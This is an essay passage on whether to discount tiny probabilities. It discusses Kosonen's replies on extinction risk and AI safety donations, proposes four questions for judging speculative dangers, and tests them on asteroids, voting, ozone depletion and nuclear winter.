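Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, rejects three arguments that an agent who discounts small probabilities can also dismiss Bostrom's argument.

Kosonen disputes the argument that an agent can ignore extinction because it is so unlikely. A bare probability threshold gives no clear answer, because the risk of extinction depends on the period considered. Tail discounting doesn't justify ignoring extinction either, because it ignores only the best and worst outcomes. There is a real chance that the future will be good, and a real chance that it will contain more suffering than happiness, which would be worse than extinction. Extinction therefore lies somewhere in the middle of the range of outcomes, where the agent still counts it.

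Another argument is that far fewer future lives are at stake once an agent ignores unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen compares giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, which would save about 2.5 lives, with spending it on AI safety. If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, humanity has to last only 265 years for AI safety to save more lives in expectation. Thorstad's point about later centuries has much less force over so short a period. The calculation is weak where it assumes how much the money would achieve. Kosonen supposes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century, and that a billion dollars would cut that chance by a hundredth, lowering the total risk by 1 in 100,000. She considers these figures conservative, but nobody has measured the effect of such spending.

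The remaining argument is that one person's contribution makes a negligible difference. By Kosonen's figures, $10,000 lowers the risk by about one in ten billion. She answers that people should consider what they can achieve together, as in her example of many asteroid defences that are each very unlikely to work.

This is her least convincing reply. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that someone who skips a seatbelt today will probably reason the same way tomorrow, and so should consider the risk over a lifetime. But that person has far less influence over what the rest of humanity does about extinction than over their own future choices. Donors who discount small probabilities still need a reason to count the combined effect of many people's actions, which they don't control.

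### Four questions to ask about a danger

Several of the justifications for ignoring speculative threats don't depend on how small the probability is, which is why they can spare the pilot and the voter. They suggest four questions:

- Is there evidence for the danger beyond the fact that somebody can imagine it? Without any, singling it out is privileging the hypothesis.
- Is there a known mechanism? A real one limits how large the harm can be and which actions would prevent it.
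- Does the best response stay the same across the rival hypotheses? If not, the argument may fail the reversal test.
- Could inquiry improve the estimate? If not, more thinking is wasted.

The answers come in degrees. A danger that does well on all four questions deserves an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which may still show that it isn't worth spending money on. We can set aside a danger that does badly until somebody finds evidence for it.

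A reader of Lewis's post gives an example of a very probable danger that doesn't justify a particular response. In an imaginary country, a woman called Cassie has made 100 precise predictions, all correct, and now predicts that the country will probably explode. Everyone could stamp their left foot together, but that is as likely to destroy the country as to save it, so they have no reason to stamp, though they do have a reason to ask Cassie more questions.

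Another reader describes how a poorly supported estimate can keep falling as people argue about it. Somebody claims that a disaster is 1% likely. A minute of argument reduces this to 0.1%, and another minute to 0.01%, with several equally good objections still to come. A listener who runs out of time at that point shouldn't multiply the stakes by 0.01%, because they can already expect the remaining objections to lower the estimate further.

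The questions sort four cases as follows:

| Case | Evidence | Mechanism | Same best response | Inquiry can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Craters and past extinctions | Orbits and collisions | Yes, search the sky | Yes |
| One vote | Past results and polls | Counting ballots | Yes, if the voter has grounds to prefer one side | Yes |
| Mugger | His word | None known | No | Hardly |
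| Donation justified only by astronomical numbers | Little or none | Often vague | Unclear | Hardly |

An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million per century. That is far below the risks most people worry about, but astronomers can search for such asteroids and calculate whether any they find are on course to hit the Earth. Searching is also safer than building a machine to deflect asteroids, because somebody might misuse the machine.

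Whether a vote is worth casting depends on what the voter knows. Someone who has no idea which party would govern better is as likely to make the result worse as to improve it, so they should find out more or not vote.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts numbers on the donation. If there could be 10²⁴ future people and $4,000 spent on malaria nets saves a life, expected value favours any other use of the $4,000 that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10²⁴. The essay imagines an independent researcher whose work might lower it by 1 in 10²⁰. By expected value, that is worth 10,000 lives. But nobody could distinguish a reduction of that size from one a thousand times smaller, or from a slight increase. The essay would round the probability down to zero. The four questions also count against the donation, but the researcher could answer them by showing what the work would change.

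A fanatic can reply, as the mugger did about opposed threats, that at these stakes even a slight balance of considerations in the researcher's favour is decisive. The questions don't refute this, but they show that the donor has no good way of telling which side the balance favours.

Whether concern about an AI catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging depends on whether the probability in dispute is that of the catastrophe or that of one person helping to prevent it. Lewis says that most people who work on AI safety don't think the danger is remote, and published estimates support them. Kosonen (2023) cites a median expert estimate of 5% for extinction from AI in the next hundred years. Karger and colleagues asked 80 specialists and 89 forecasters with good records about extinction from any cause before 2100, and in 2023 reported median estimates of 6% and 1% respectively. These figures rest largely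 on judgement, and the two groups still disagreed after long discussion, but even 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. One person's effect on the danger is much harder to estimate. A reader of Lewis's post estimates the effect of a year's research by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. Another reader warns that research done long before the technology arrives might speed it up or entrench early mistakes. To avoid arguing like a mugger, somebody answering these doubts has to explain how the research would reduce the danger, and not just point to 10⁵² future lives.

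### A far-fetched danger that was real

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. This sounded unlikely because the gases react with almost nothing, which was partly why manufacturers used them. But scientists had already detected them in the air far from any factory, and laboratory work had shown that chlorine destroys ozone. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases would drift upwards until sunlight broke them apart and released their chlorine. No rival theory suggested that releasing more of the gases would protect the ozone, and measurements in the upper atmosphere could test the prediction. The danger therefore did well on all four questions years before British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985.

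Nuclear winter also deserved attention, though nobody has confirmed that it would happen. According to The New York Review of Books, Carl Sagan and four colleagues argued in 1983 that fires after even a limited nuclear war could darken the upper atmosphere for years and cause worldwide famine. Other scientists could check the calculations without waiting for a war, and avoiding war was the best response whether or not Sagan was right.

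But a sensible agent using the questions in 1960 would have dismissed a real danger. Anyone who claimed then that spray cans would destroy the ozone layer would have had no measurements and no mechanism to support the claim. An agent that can't examine every possibility will sometimes make this mistake, but it can do so less often by supporting general research, which doesn't require it to guess in advance which strange story is right. James Lovelock, for example, was interested in using chlorofluorocarbons to trace the movement of air when he detected them over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and he wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard.
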